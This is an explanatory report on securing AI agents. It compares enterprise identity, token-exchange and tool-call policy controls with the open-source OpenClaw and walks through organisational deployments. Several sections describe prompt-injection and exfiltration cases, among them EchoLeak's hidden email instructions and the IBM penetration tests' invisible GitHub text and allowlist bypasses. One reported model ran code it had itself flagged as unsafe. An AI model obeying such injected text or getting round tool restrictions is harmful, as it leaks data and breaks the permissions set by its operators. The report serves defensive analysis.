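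### An identity for the agent

To give agents their own accounts in Entra, an organisation first creates a blueprint, a template for one kind of agent, and then creates individual agent identities from it. According to Microsoft, the blueprint holds the credentials, and every agent made from it inherits the permissions granted to it. This saves work, but a permission granted carelessly to the blueprint also goes to all of those agents.

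Entra also requires each agent identity to have a sponsor, a person or group that decides whether the organisation still needs the agent. Microsoft distinguishes the sponsor from the owner, who handles technical problems and incidents. Shambaugh couldn't find the person behind MJ Rathbun, but a company that keeps these records can look up who is responsible for one of its agents.

An agent that works like a member of a team can have a full user account as well. According to Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity*, this account can have a mailbox and a place in the organisation chart, but it can't have a password, so nobody can guess one or trick a person into revealing it.

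Google gives each agent a 24-hour digital certificate and renews it automatically. It also ties the agent's access tokens for Google Cloud services to this certificate, so someone who copies only the token can't use it on another machine. An ordinary OAuth token, like those in OpenClaw's folder, usually works for anyone who has a copy until it expires or the service revokes it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software agents in February 2026. The paper asked for comments and set no requirements.

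### Access on behalf of a user

An agent with its own account still can't find an invoice in an employee's mailbox unless it gets access to that mailbox. The usual method is the on-behalf-of flow, in which the agent exchanges one token for another. Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities* describes roughly these steps:

1. The employee signs in to the agent's app, which receives a token that works only for the app.
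2. The employee asks for the invoice, and the model produces a call to the mail service.
3. The app sends its token to Entra and requests another one for the mail service.
4. Entra checks the organisation's rules, such as whether the employee has completed a second login step, and issues the new token.
5. The mail service checks this token and returns the messages.

The new token works for the mail service but not for the company's file store, which needs another exchange. The agent can't do more than the employee could, and the token's permissions can narrow its access further. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026) introduces a version in which the new token carries the identities of both the user and the agent, so the service that receives it can tell an employee's own request from the agent's.

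A home user's OAuth token also has scopes and an expiry date. The main difference is that an employee can't widen the agent's access alone. According to *Agent On Behalf Of Oauth Flow* (2026), an AI-generated summary of changes to Microsoft's documentation, agent identities can't open a consent page for the user, so an administrator has to authorise the agent's permissions in advance. A manipulated agent therefore can't get more access by asking an employee to click "Accept".

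AWS's AgentCore keeps tokens and keys in an encrypted vault. It limits each credential to the combination of agent and user that obtained it, so an agent working for one employee can't use another employee's mail token. By contrast, all the agents on an OpenClaw gateway use the same folder of stored logins.

None of this stops prompt injection, because the agent opens hostile messages with a perfectly valid token.

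### Checking tool calls outside the model

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends treating the model as an untrusted party. AWS therefore puts a gateway between the agent and its remote tools. The gateway compares each call with rules written in Cedar, an open-source language for access policies. A call *c* goes through only under this condition:

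*c* runs if at least one "permit" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule matches it.

A company might write these simplified rules for an agent that handles invoices:

```
permit  search_mail
permit  send_mail   when the recipient's address belongs to the company
forbid  send_mail   when the recipient is the all-staff list
```

| Tool call | Does a permit rule match? | Does a forbid rule match? | Result |
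|---|---|---|---|
| Send the invoice to a colleague | Yes | No | Runs |
| Send it to an outside address | No | No | Blocked |
| Send it to the all-staff list | Yes | Yes | Blocked |
| Delete an email | No | No | Blocked |

Unlike OpenClaw's tool policy, Cedar rules can depend on a call's arguments, so they can allow the agent to send mail to some people and not others. They can also use facts about the user, such as a department or customer tier. These facts come from the signed login token, and the model can't change them. If the rules block a tool in every case, AgentCore leaves it out of the list that the model receives, so the delete tool in the example wouldn't appear in the prompt.

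Administrators make mistakes in rules, and some are hard to spot. In one of AWS's examples, a rule blocks bulk discounts on all limited-edition products. Someone then adds a condition so that the rule applies only to orders of more than 200 units. The longer rule looks stricter, but it no longer blocks the discount on an order for 73 limited-edition units. Cedar has no loops, which makes it simple enough for software to analyse mathematically, and AWS's analysis tool detects that the new rule permits more. No such tool could compare two versions of SOUL.md, because it is written in ordinary language.

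The gateway can check only the traffic that passes through it. If the agent also has a shell and an open internet connection, a command might contact another service directly. The rules in the example also can't verify that the attached invoice is genuine or that the employee asked for it.

Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list semantic governance policies, in preview since June 29, which compare a proposed tool call with the user's intent and with business rules written in plain English. Google's check therefore uses more information than OpenClaw's automatic reviewer. Like that reviewer, it uses a language model, and its decisions are less predictable than those of a Cedar rule.

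### Data-loss rules, logs and revocation

Data-loss rules restrict actions based on the content of a message or file. Microsoft extended its rules to autonomous agents in November 2025. They can stop an agent from opening files with a confidentiality label or emailing sensitive data outside the organisation. They should work well for card numbers, which have a recognisable format, and less well for an unlabelled list of next year's prices.

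An agent's activity also goes into logs that the employee normally can't delete. Google's logs show both the agent's and the user's identities when an agent acts for a user. Microsoft says that Entra's audit logs don't distinguish agent identities from other accounts by default, and that an action by an agent's user account appears as a user's action. An investigator has to look up the account's ID to find out that it belongs to an agent. Entra's sign-in logs, however, have a filter for agents.

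To stop an agent, an administrator can disable its identity, which prevents it from obtaining new tokens. A token it already has may keep working, because Entra normally rechecks its access rules only when the token expires or a critical event occurs. If the token has 60 minutes left and nothing triggers an earlier check, an agent limited to two deletions a minute could delete another 120 emails. Disabling the identity also doesn't block access through an API key, because that access doesn't use an Entra token.

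An agent's permissions can remain after it is disabled or deleted. A disabled Entra identity keeps all its permissions, so they return without a new review if someone enables it again. On Google's platform, deleting an agent leaves its permissions behind as inactive entries. A replacement agent can't use them because it gets a new identifier, even if it has the same name and code. Google's arrangement is safer, but someone still has to remove the inactive entries.

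### Which controls are on by default?

| Control | General release | What happens before an administrator adds rules |
|---|---|---|
| Entra access rules for agents | May 2026, with Entra Agent ID | Entra grants every token request from an agent |
| Entra risk detection for agents | Part of the same product family | Entra records that an agent is high-risk but still issues tokens |
| AgentCore Policy | March 2026 | The agent can call any tool available through the gateway |
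| Google's Agent Gateway | July 2026 | The gateway blocks tools that nobody has registered and authorised |

Google has the strictest default of the three, at least for customers who have set up its gateway. Model Armor, which checks for prompt injection and leaks, is optional, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview*. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud expands Gemini enterprise agent controls*, reported the gateway and Google's agent identities as generally available on July 30.

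Entra's default is looser than many customers probably expect, although a token still carries only the permissions someone has granted the agent. Trend Micro's *Configure Policy Engine for AgentCore Gateway* warns that agents can use every tool on the gateway if it has no policy engine. Once a customer attaches one, the gateway blocks everything unless a rule permits it.

AWS, Microsoft and Google all let administrators test rules in a mode that logs violations without blocking them. This is a sensible way to avoid disrupting work, but if a company never leaves test mode, its rules never block anything.

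In Entra, an administrator also needs separate rules for an agent acting on behalf of a user, an agent acting as itself, and an agent with its own user account, because a rule for one case doesn't cover the other two. These settings are about as easy to get wrong as OpenClaw's.

### One invoice in three deployments

Suppose an employee asks an agent to find a supplier's latest invoice in the mail and send it to a colleague in accounts.

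In the default OpenClaw installation, the employee has connected their mailbox with permission to read and send. The hardened installation uses the `all` sandbox setting, a read-only token for the employee's mailbox, and a separate mail address for the agent. Its owner has installed a plugin that blocks messages to anyone outside a short list. The enterprise deployment combines an Entra identity with an AWS gateway. This pairing is realistic because Microsoft publishes instructions for securing Bedrock agents with Entra. The administrator has turned on the access, recipient and data-loss rules.

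| Step | Default OpenClaw | Hardened OpenClaw | Enterprise deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request arrives | Identity: the employee's Telegram account. Check: permitted senders. Log: local transcript | The same | Identity: the employee's work account. Check: login rules. Log: central sign-in log |
| The agent gets access to the mailbox | Identity: the employee. Check: the mail service accepts the stored token. Log: the mail provider's, if any | The same, but the token can only read | Identity: the employee, with the agent named. Check: Entra's rules. Log: central sign-in log |
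| The agent searches and opens emails | Identity: the employee. Check: tool policy, which allows the mail tool. Log: local transcript | The same | Identity: the employee, with the agent named. Check: the gateway's rules. Log: central gateway log |
| The agent sends the invoice | Identity: the employee. Check: the call has the right fields. Log: local transcript and sent mail | Identity: the agent's own address. Check: the list of recipients. Log: local transcript and the agent's sent mail | Identity: the employee, with the agent named. Check: the recipient and the content. Log: central logs |

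If nothing goes wrong, the colleague gets the same invoice in all three cases. The outcomes differ when one of the emails in the search results is malicious.

Say the email contains an instruction to forward a contract to an outside address. If the model follows it, the default installation sends the contract. The hardened installation and the enterprise deployment both block the message, because the recipient isn't permitted.

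If the instruction is instead to send a salary file to another employee, the hardened installation blocks this too, unless that employee is on its short list. The enterprise rule permits any company address, so only the data-loss rule can stop the message, and only if it identifies the file as sensitive. The hardened installation can be stricter because its list covers one person's errands, while the enterprise policy has to suit a whole department.

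A forged invoice with the attacker's bank details would get through in every deployment. The agent would read an email that looks like the supplier's and send the attachment to the right colleague, as the employee asked. To catch the forgery, someone in accounts has to compare the bank details with the supplier's earlier ones.

For this errand, a well-configured OpenClaw is almost as restricted as the enterprise deployment. But the owner of the installation can remove the plugin in a minute when it becomes annoying, whereas the employee would have to persuade an administrator to lift the restriction.

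### Differences of design and of configuration

| | OpenClaw with default settings | Typical enterprise deployment | Where the difference comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets policy | The owner, at any time | An administrator | Configuration, since an organisation can also administer an OpenClaw gateway |
| Identity | Usually the user's own accounts | The agent's account, or the user's with the agent named | Both. An owner can create separate accounts, but a token naming both parties needs the service's support |
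| Default permissions | Shell commands run without approval | Anything from all available tools to none | Configuration |
| Isolation | Tools run on the host, and users of one gateway share a trust boundary | Usually a provider's container, of varying quality | Configuration for the sandbox, design for the shared trust boundary |
| Secrets | Files and databases on the gateway's machine | An encrypted vault that checks the agent and user | Mostly design |
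| Extensions | The owner or the agent installs them | A register of approved tools, if the organisation enforces it | Configuration |
| Logs | Transcripts that the owner can delete | Central logs, which may not identify agents clearly | Mostly configuration, since an owner can copy logs elsewhere |
| Updates | The owner installs them | The provider updates its services, and the customer updates its own code | Design |
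| Revocation | The owner revokes tokens at each service | An administrator disables one identity, but API keys need separate action | Design |
| Liability | Mostly the owner, because the licence excludes any warranty | The organisation and the provider, depending on contract and law | Neither |

The settings in the configuration rows account for much of the difference in safety, and OpenClaw's developers could change some of them in a single release. Google made this kind of change to CodeMender, an agent that finds and repairs security flaws from a developer's own computer. On August 4, 2026, Google added a sandbox but left it off by default so that the agent could download software freely. Eight days later, it turned the sandbox on by default.

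The shared trust boundary is harder to change, and the OpenClaw project closes reports without action if they assume hostile users on one gateway. A company can buy one AgentCore service for a thousand employees and rely on the vault to keep their tokens separate, but it would need many OpenClaw gateways to do the same.

The updates row also has an exception. In July 2026 Google fixed a flaw in web applications generated with its Agent Studio. The flaw could let an attacker make an application's server send requests to unintended addresses. The fix didn't reach applications that had already been created or deployed, so customers had to generate these again and deploy the new version, much as the owner of an OpenClaw gateway has to install an update.

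Enterprise customers can negotiate liability with a vendor, but they can't simply blame the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot misinformed the passenger about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. An organisation whose agent sends a customer a mistaken promise would probably be treated the same way.

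An open-source harness can also run inside enterprise controls, as OpenClaw's does in Microsoft Scout and NVIDIA's NemoClaw. So the invoice comparison is mostly about who administers the agent and where its rules are enforced, and less about whether its code is public.

### What open-source agents do better

Outsiders such as Suwansathit and colleagues can examine OpenClaw's code, but a customer of a proprietary agent mostly has to accept the provider's description. Some enterprise components are open source too, including Cedar and its analysis tool, but that doesn't let customers inspect the service that applies the rules.

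A self-hosted agent with a local model can keep its data on the owner's hardware, while an enterprise deployment usually creates more copies in the provider's logs and monitoring tools. These copies help investigators, but they also let administrators see what employees ask their agents. Microsoft's tool for detecting risky behaviour by agents and staff replaces users' names with pseudonyms by default.

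OpenClaw's owner can also choose a model and keep it. Google's platform offers models from several companies, including Anthropic and xAI, but withdraws them on its own schedule. On July 8, 2026, it announced that the Grok 4.1 models would stop working on August 20. It also set October 21 as the end date for its hosted version of Llama 3.3 70B, which had been one of OpenClaw's default models. Someone who has downloaded Llama can run it for as long as they like. However, models with downloadable weights can be less resistant to injection, as Kurakin and colleagues found.

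Cost also matters, especially for small organisations. Microsoft licenses Agent 365 per user, and access rules for autonomous agents require a further Entra or Microsoft 365 licence. OpenClaw's approvals, sandbox and sender lists are free but take time to set up.

### Two penetration tests of proprietary agents

In 2025, IBM researchers ran penetration tests, which are attacks on a system with its maker's permission, against two proprietary agent products. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) report that they managed to run their own commands on the infrastructure behind both. This happened even though one would reasonably expect a company with formal code reviews to make fewer basic mistakes than volunteers.

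When a developer added a tag to a problem report on GitHub, the first product analysed the report and proposed a repair. Anyone able to post a report could hide instructions in it, using formatting that made the text invisible on the web page but left it in the assistant's input. The product's team said that a developer who added the tag was consenting to "any and all actions performed by the agent", although the developer could not see the hidden instructions on the page.

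The assistant could run only commands on an allowlist, with some dangerous options banned. But the list included `find` and `sed`, which have lesser-known features that can start other programs. OpenClaw had the same kind of flaw with `sort`.

Once the researchers could run commands, they faced few further restrictions. The assistant's container could connect to an outside server and had access to cloud storage holding copies of other repositories that used the service. The company's monitoring didn't flag the activity because it came from a trusted internal service.

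The second product let customers build their own chatbots and add tools written in Python. When the researchers asked for code that would open a remote connection, the model flagged it as potentially unsafe and ran it anyway. Customers could also run code from a debugging screen without involving the model, so the server would have been exposed even if the model had refused. Some files from earlier sessions remained in the container, and one customer might have been able to read another customer's files.

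Two products are too few to show how common such flaws are. The team had access to the first product's source code, which sped up the work, and the second was a development playground whose makers expected customers to add protection later. Both tests are also older than the current enterprise platforms. For example, Google's sandbox for untrusted shell commands became generally available only on September 9, 2026. Still, the tests are good evidence that closed code and formal review don't prevent the mistakes OpenClaw is well known for.

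Eykholt and colleagues recommend sandboxes, detailed access rules, checks on inputs and outputs, and better logs for all agents. They praise OpenClaw's many layers of defence but find its rules hard to understand, because settings for the whole system, an agent, a session and a tool can override one another. An automatic audit may not catch the resulting mistakes, since a rule can be valid and still not do what its author intended.

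### A leak from Microsoft's office assistant

In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's mail and documents. An attacker only had to send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email together with internal documents, follow the instructions, and put private data into the address of an image. The employee's browser would then load the image automatically, sending the data out.

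The employee had signed in properly, Copilot was allowed to read the documents, and no software had to exceed its permissions. An agent identity would have made the event easier to trace but wouldn't have prevented it. A strict limit on outgoing connections would have helped more. The later Copilot Cowork leak that Willison described also used images in messages, so Microsoft had evidently not closed this route in every product.

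Microsoft said that EchoLeak had affected no customers, and it repaired the flaw on its own servers without customers having to do anything.

### The theft from Binance

In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company found the attackers had used a sham interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools. *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that these helped the attackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on the exchange's wallets.

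The AI tool was only one part of a months-long campaign that relied heavily on deceiving people. The security executive Ori Segal argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the other steps needed no AI, and that the only new element was the victim's own tool. The theft is therefore weak evidence about how often company agents fail, but stronger evidence about how much harm a failure can do, since an internal tool can reach systems that no home user's agent could.

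It also fits the IBM team's observation that security software tends to look for outsiders, so it may mistake an attacker who works through a company's own AI tool for an employee. Rules on each tool call could limit what such an attacker does if they allow less than the engineers' own permissions.

*Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Binance afterwards rebuilt systems and revoked the affected engineers' credentials and tokens. An organisation with central control over its accounts can revoke access quickly for many people at once, but it can't reverse cryptocurrency transfers that have already gone through. By October 31 the exchange had replenished 98 percent of the affected token assets.

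## What happens when open-source agents enter organisations?

A company can apply its controls only to agents it knows about. An employee can often connect OpenClaw to a work account without telling the IT department, and the agent then acts with that employee's logins.

### An agent with a borrowed login

Suppose a sales manager runs OpenClaw on a Mac mini at home and connects it to her work mail and her company's customer database. One night the agent downloads 3,000 customer records for a report. The database accepts the request because it comes with her valid token. The log shows her name and may also name the connected app. But if the agent works through a browser in which she is already logged in, the log entry looks as if she had downloaded the records herself.

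If the records later turn up somewhere else, the company can't easily tell whether the cause was the manager herself, a mistake by the agent, a hostile email or a thief. OpenClaw's transcript might show which it was, but it is on her private computer.

Security Boulevard (2026) describes a trend of employees "delegating their own app and data entitlements" to unvetted agents. Some of these employees have access to much more than email. Palo Alto Networks' *How Autonomous AI Agents Like Openclaw are Reshaping Enterprise Identity Security* warns that an agent on a developer's laptop could read server keys and change source code.

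### How common is it?

In less than a week of analysis, the security vendor Token Security (2026) found employees actively using OpenClaw at 22 percent of its customers. This is the best available figure, but the vendor has an interest in the problem looking large. It called the software Clawdbot, so the analysis probably dates from around January 2026.

The 22 percent is a share of companies, so a firm with one user counts as much as a firm with hundreds. If employees chose independently and every company had 1,000 employees, about one user per 4,000 employees would produce that share. With 100 employees per company, it would take about one in 400. The figure is therefore compatible with very rare use, though a single user can cause a leak. It also comes from one vendor's customers, who are not a random sample of companies, and the analysis may have missed agents on private machines.

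Other vendors have measured AI use at work in general. Gomez (2026) reports in *Shadow AI, Rogue Agents, and Data Leaks*, written for the internet company Akamai, that nearly half of workplace AI conversations go through personal accounts. This suggests that people readily use private tools for work, but it does not show that they run agents. Okta, which sells login software, found in its survey *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) that 65 percent of executives thought their AI policy was "very clear", while 57 percent of knowledge workers found such policies unclear, hard to find or missing. Some people who install an agent may therefore not know that they are breaking a rule.

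Use may also have changed since January. Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, notes that public interest in OpenClaw had fallen substantially by August from its March peak. In *OpenClaw Enterprise*, a post on the project's own blog, Lin (2026) writes that organisations have deployed few persistent agents and that most IT departments ban them by default. Lin bases this on feedback from organisations and gives no numbers.

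### China's restrictions

In March 2026 Chinese government agencies and state-owned firms, including the largest banks, received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reports that several had to report existing installations to their superiors for security checks and possible removal. For some staff the ban also covered personal phones on the company's network, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). Both outlets carry the same story, which relies on unnamed sources.

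Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* describes public guidelines from the vulnerability database of China's industry ministry and a separate warning from the central bank about AI in finance.

At the same time, local governments in several technology and manufacturing centres announced measures to build an industry around OpenClaw. The two policies can coexist, because a city can encourage local firms to sell agents while Beijing keeps those agents away from state banks' records.

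Asking staff to report what they had already installed was probably the most useful measure, since a new ban does not revoke tokens that an agent already holds. The reported measures covered office machines and company networks, so they would not have stopped an employee from connecting a work account to an agent at home unless the account itself blocked the connection.

These reports are from March, so the notices may no longer apply. Chinese companies have not abandoned the software. OpenClaw lists Tencent and Microsoft among its foundation's more than thirty sponsors.

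### Microsoft's change of course

Microsoft's chief executive told a Morgan Stanley audience in March that he found OpenClaw innovative but considered it a risk (Barry, 2026, *Satya Nadella Called OpenClaw a 'Virus.'*). By May 1, more than 3,000 Microsoft employees were using an OpenClaw-based desktop called ClawPilot every day, up from 100 a week earlier, according to GeekWire. The company announced Scout in June.

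The reversal is smaller than it sounds, because Microsoft surrounded OpenClaw with controls that the ordinary version lacks. In an interview with two of Scout's builders, Microsoft explains that every software package comes through a signed internal supply chain, and that Scout treats the agent's container as untrusted and keeps the login tokens and policy outside it. Microsoft (2026) adds that the agent can contact only approved destinations and that some sensitive actions can require a person's approval. The release was experimental, and customers had to join an early-access programme, configure device policies and formally opt in to get it.

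Microsoft has since turned to Autopilot, which Spataro (2026) announced in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* on November 17 was beginning to reach early-access customers. The user gives the agent a name and a continuing goal, and it works in the background. *Copilot Autopilot is coming* (Quickenden, 2026) describes a demonstration in which it drafted 40 replies and queued them for a person to edit. Quickenden calls Autopilot's approach fundamentally different from OpenClaw's. It isn't clear whether Autopilot contains any of the OpenClaw code used in Scout.

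Microsoft also sells controls for agents that employees bring themselves. At its Build conference it introduced Microsoft Execution Containers, which, according to Cloud Wars, let an administrator define an agent's limits once and have Windows enforce them, including for OpenClaw. In November, Microsoft (2026) announced tools that find agents on employees' computers and can restrict a risky one without taking away the employee's own access. If these tools work reliably, they remove much of the difficulty with agents that use employees' logins. But they can do little about an agent on a Mac mini that the employer doesn't manage.

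### One gateway per tenant

An organisation that wants to run OpenClaw itself must deal with the shared trust boundary. The usual solution is one gateway per tenant, where a tenant may be a single employee or a team whose members trust one another. *ADR-002* (2026), a design record for one such system, gives reasons for this separation besides privacy, including tenants' different workloads and the need to evaluate each tenant's policy separately. Trilogy AI's *From Multi-Tier to Multi-Tenant* considers a firm that wants each of its 50 employees to have their own agents, secrets and channels without sharing a running gateway.

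According to OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting*, each tenant in the experimental `openclaw fleet` tool needs its own channel accounts, so 50 employees who want to use Telegram need 50 bots. The tenants' containers have general internet access unless the organisation adds its own firewall to restrict it.

Whoever administers the host can read every tenant's data and keys, and the project says it does not aim to protect against a compromised host. It recommends separate virtual machines or physical computers for tenants who don't trust the same administrator.

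Organisations usually add several other controls:

- Company sign-in puts a proxy in front of the gateway. A tutorial from iximiuz Labs has the proxy check the employee's identity throughout the connection, not just at login. It suits a single department but doesn't separate tenants.
- Approved skills come from a collection that the organisation has reviewed. Red Hat also offers to filter an agent's tools according to identity.
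- Restricted outgoing connections limit the agent to listed services.
- Forwarded logs go to a separate system as the agent works, so an employee who deletes a transcript doesn't delete the only copy.

OpenClaw Enterprise, announced in September 2026, is meant to combine such controls in one open-source package. OpenAI started the project and donated it to the foundation. OpenAI and Red Hat are now piloting it. Lin recommends it only for internal pilots until version 1.0 is released. Quickenden reports that this version had not appeared by mid-November.

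### The United Nations University deployment

The most fully described case is a platform that gives each person a private OpenClaw workspace in a browser. The platform's builders write in United Nations University's *Multi-User OpenClaw* that the most direct danger of sharing an installation is OpenClaw's default of putting all direct messages in a single conversation.

Suppose two colleagues share an agent with this setting. On Monday, one pastes in a contract and an access key. On Tuesday, the other asks what the agent has been working on. Monday's messages are still in the agent's context, so the model can answer from them without using any tool.

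With only separate sessions, colleagues could still search each other's transcripts. The university also gave each user separate computing, storage and secrets. Its 93 automated tests check that nothing leaks from one workspace to another.

The platform runs OpenClaw's code unmodified, so updating it takes only a change of version number. When an employee signs in with a work account, the platform writes a configuration file for that person and starts a container. Inside the container, the agent has no administrator rights and can write only to the user's folder. If anyone edits the security settings, the platform detects the change from the file's cryptographic fingerprint and restores the original. Neither the employee nor a manipulated agent can quietly loosen the rules, as either could on a laptop.

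A workspace shuts down after 30 minutes without use and starts again three minutes before a scheduled job. For 300 to 400 registered users, the university puts infrastructure costs below $450 a month, or at most $1.50 per person. This figure probably excludes staff time and the computer that runs the shared models.

OpenClaw documents several ways of logging in to the gateway, so the builders' claim that it has no authentication is too strong. It did lack a separate account for each employee. The worst case is also more serious than the builders describe once a user adds a Slack or GitHub token, because the agent can then post messages or change code outside the workspace. Their description, bad files that a user can delete and replace within a minute, is true of an empty workspace.

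Users can add keys for 19 providers without an administrator's approval, and some of these providers host models that would then receive the text of users' work. Users can also install more than 700 community skills, although the university warns of malicious ones on ClawHub. The container limits the damage, but an organisation handling confidential files should probably restrict which providers and skills users can add.

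### What the extra layer leaves open

| Risk | What a wrapped installation can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| One employee sees another's chats and keys | Give each a separate gateway | The host's administrator can see both |
| The agent deletes personal files | Keep it off the employee's laptop | It can delete work it has access to |
| A stranger logs in to the gateway | Require company sign-in | A stranger's email can still reach the model |
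| The agent sends data to an unknown server | Block unlisted addresses | It can send data through Slack, GitHub or another approved service |
| An employee hides what happened | Forward the logs | Somebody has to read them |

Authority shared within a team is the hardest of the remaining problems to see. In one of the university's examples, a colleague mentions a user's agent in Slack and asks about the errors in yesterday's report. The agent keeps the two people's conversations separate but answers both from the same workspace, so isolation between workspaces doesn't help. If the user has also stored a list of salaries there, the colleague can ask about that too.

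OpenAI's internal agent Androidclaw has much more authority. An employee quoted by Lin says it can investigate a vague complaint about glitchy streaming, write a fix and merge it into the code. Someone who is allowed to post in the team's channel but not to change the code could therefore get it changed by asking the agent. Separate gateways for different teams would not prevent this within one team, though OpenAI may have other checks.

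Prompt injection through permitted channels also remains a risk. The university puts the agent's web browser in a separate environment and adds a second agent to keep hostile pages away from keys. This should protect the keys better than a single agent would, but the browser can fill in forms, which also lets it send data out. The platform can also forward selected emails from Gmail to Slack, using a filter that the agent changes on request. A manipulated agent could presumably widen the filter, and the forwarding would continue after the workspace shut down.

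### Ban it or supply a safer version?

The case for banning agents is strong where the data belongs to other people. A bank's customers could lose a great deal in a leak, and they benefit little when an employee uses an agent to sort email. Organisations can also impose a ban quickly, while the official tools for safe deployment are still experimental or meant for pilots. A short, clear rule would also help the many workers who can't find or understand their employer's policy.

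The main objection to bans is that people work around them. An article on the Cloud Security Alliance's website, based on data from the compliance company Vanta, argues that a banned tool may well be back in use within days. The data covers thousands of businesses, but Vanta sells software for finding such tools. The article is also about workplace software in general, and an agent that has been doing someone's chores is harder to give up than most software.

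An approved version lets employees use the agent without breaking company rules, and gives the company logs and a way to revoke access. It will also attract more users. Suppose one employee in 4,000 used the agent secretly and one in ten uses the official version. With 400 times as many users, the official version would have to cause 1/400 as many incidents per user to keep the total the same. Approval therefore may not reduce the total number of incidents, though a company may accept more of them in return for more useful work.

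Token Security, whose recommendations SecurityBrief UK summarises, advises companies to revoke unauthorised connections to their accounts, monitor or block traffic to the agent's infrastructure, and offer an approved alternative. Revoking connections matters most because it works wherever the agent is running. If the mail service refuses every app that an administrator hasn't approved, the sales manager's Mac mini never gets a token. She could still let the agent use her logged-in browser, but the company can limit that by accepting logins only from its own devices.

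Banks and government agencies are better off banning these agents, and enforcing the ban at the account level, until the tools mature. Organisations with less to lose can start with a pilot that needs no private data. One suitable example from the university is an agent that collects the day's AI news from the web and posts a summary to a single Slack channel.
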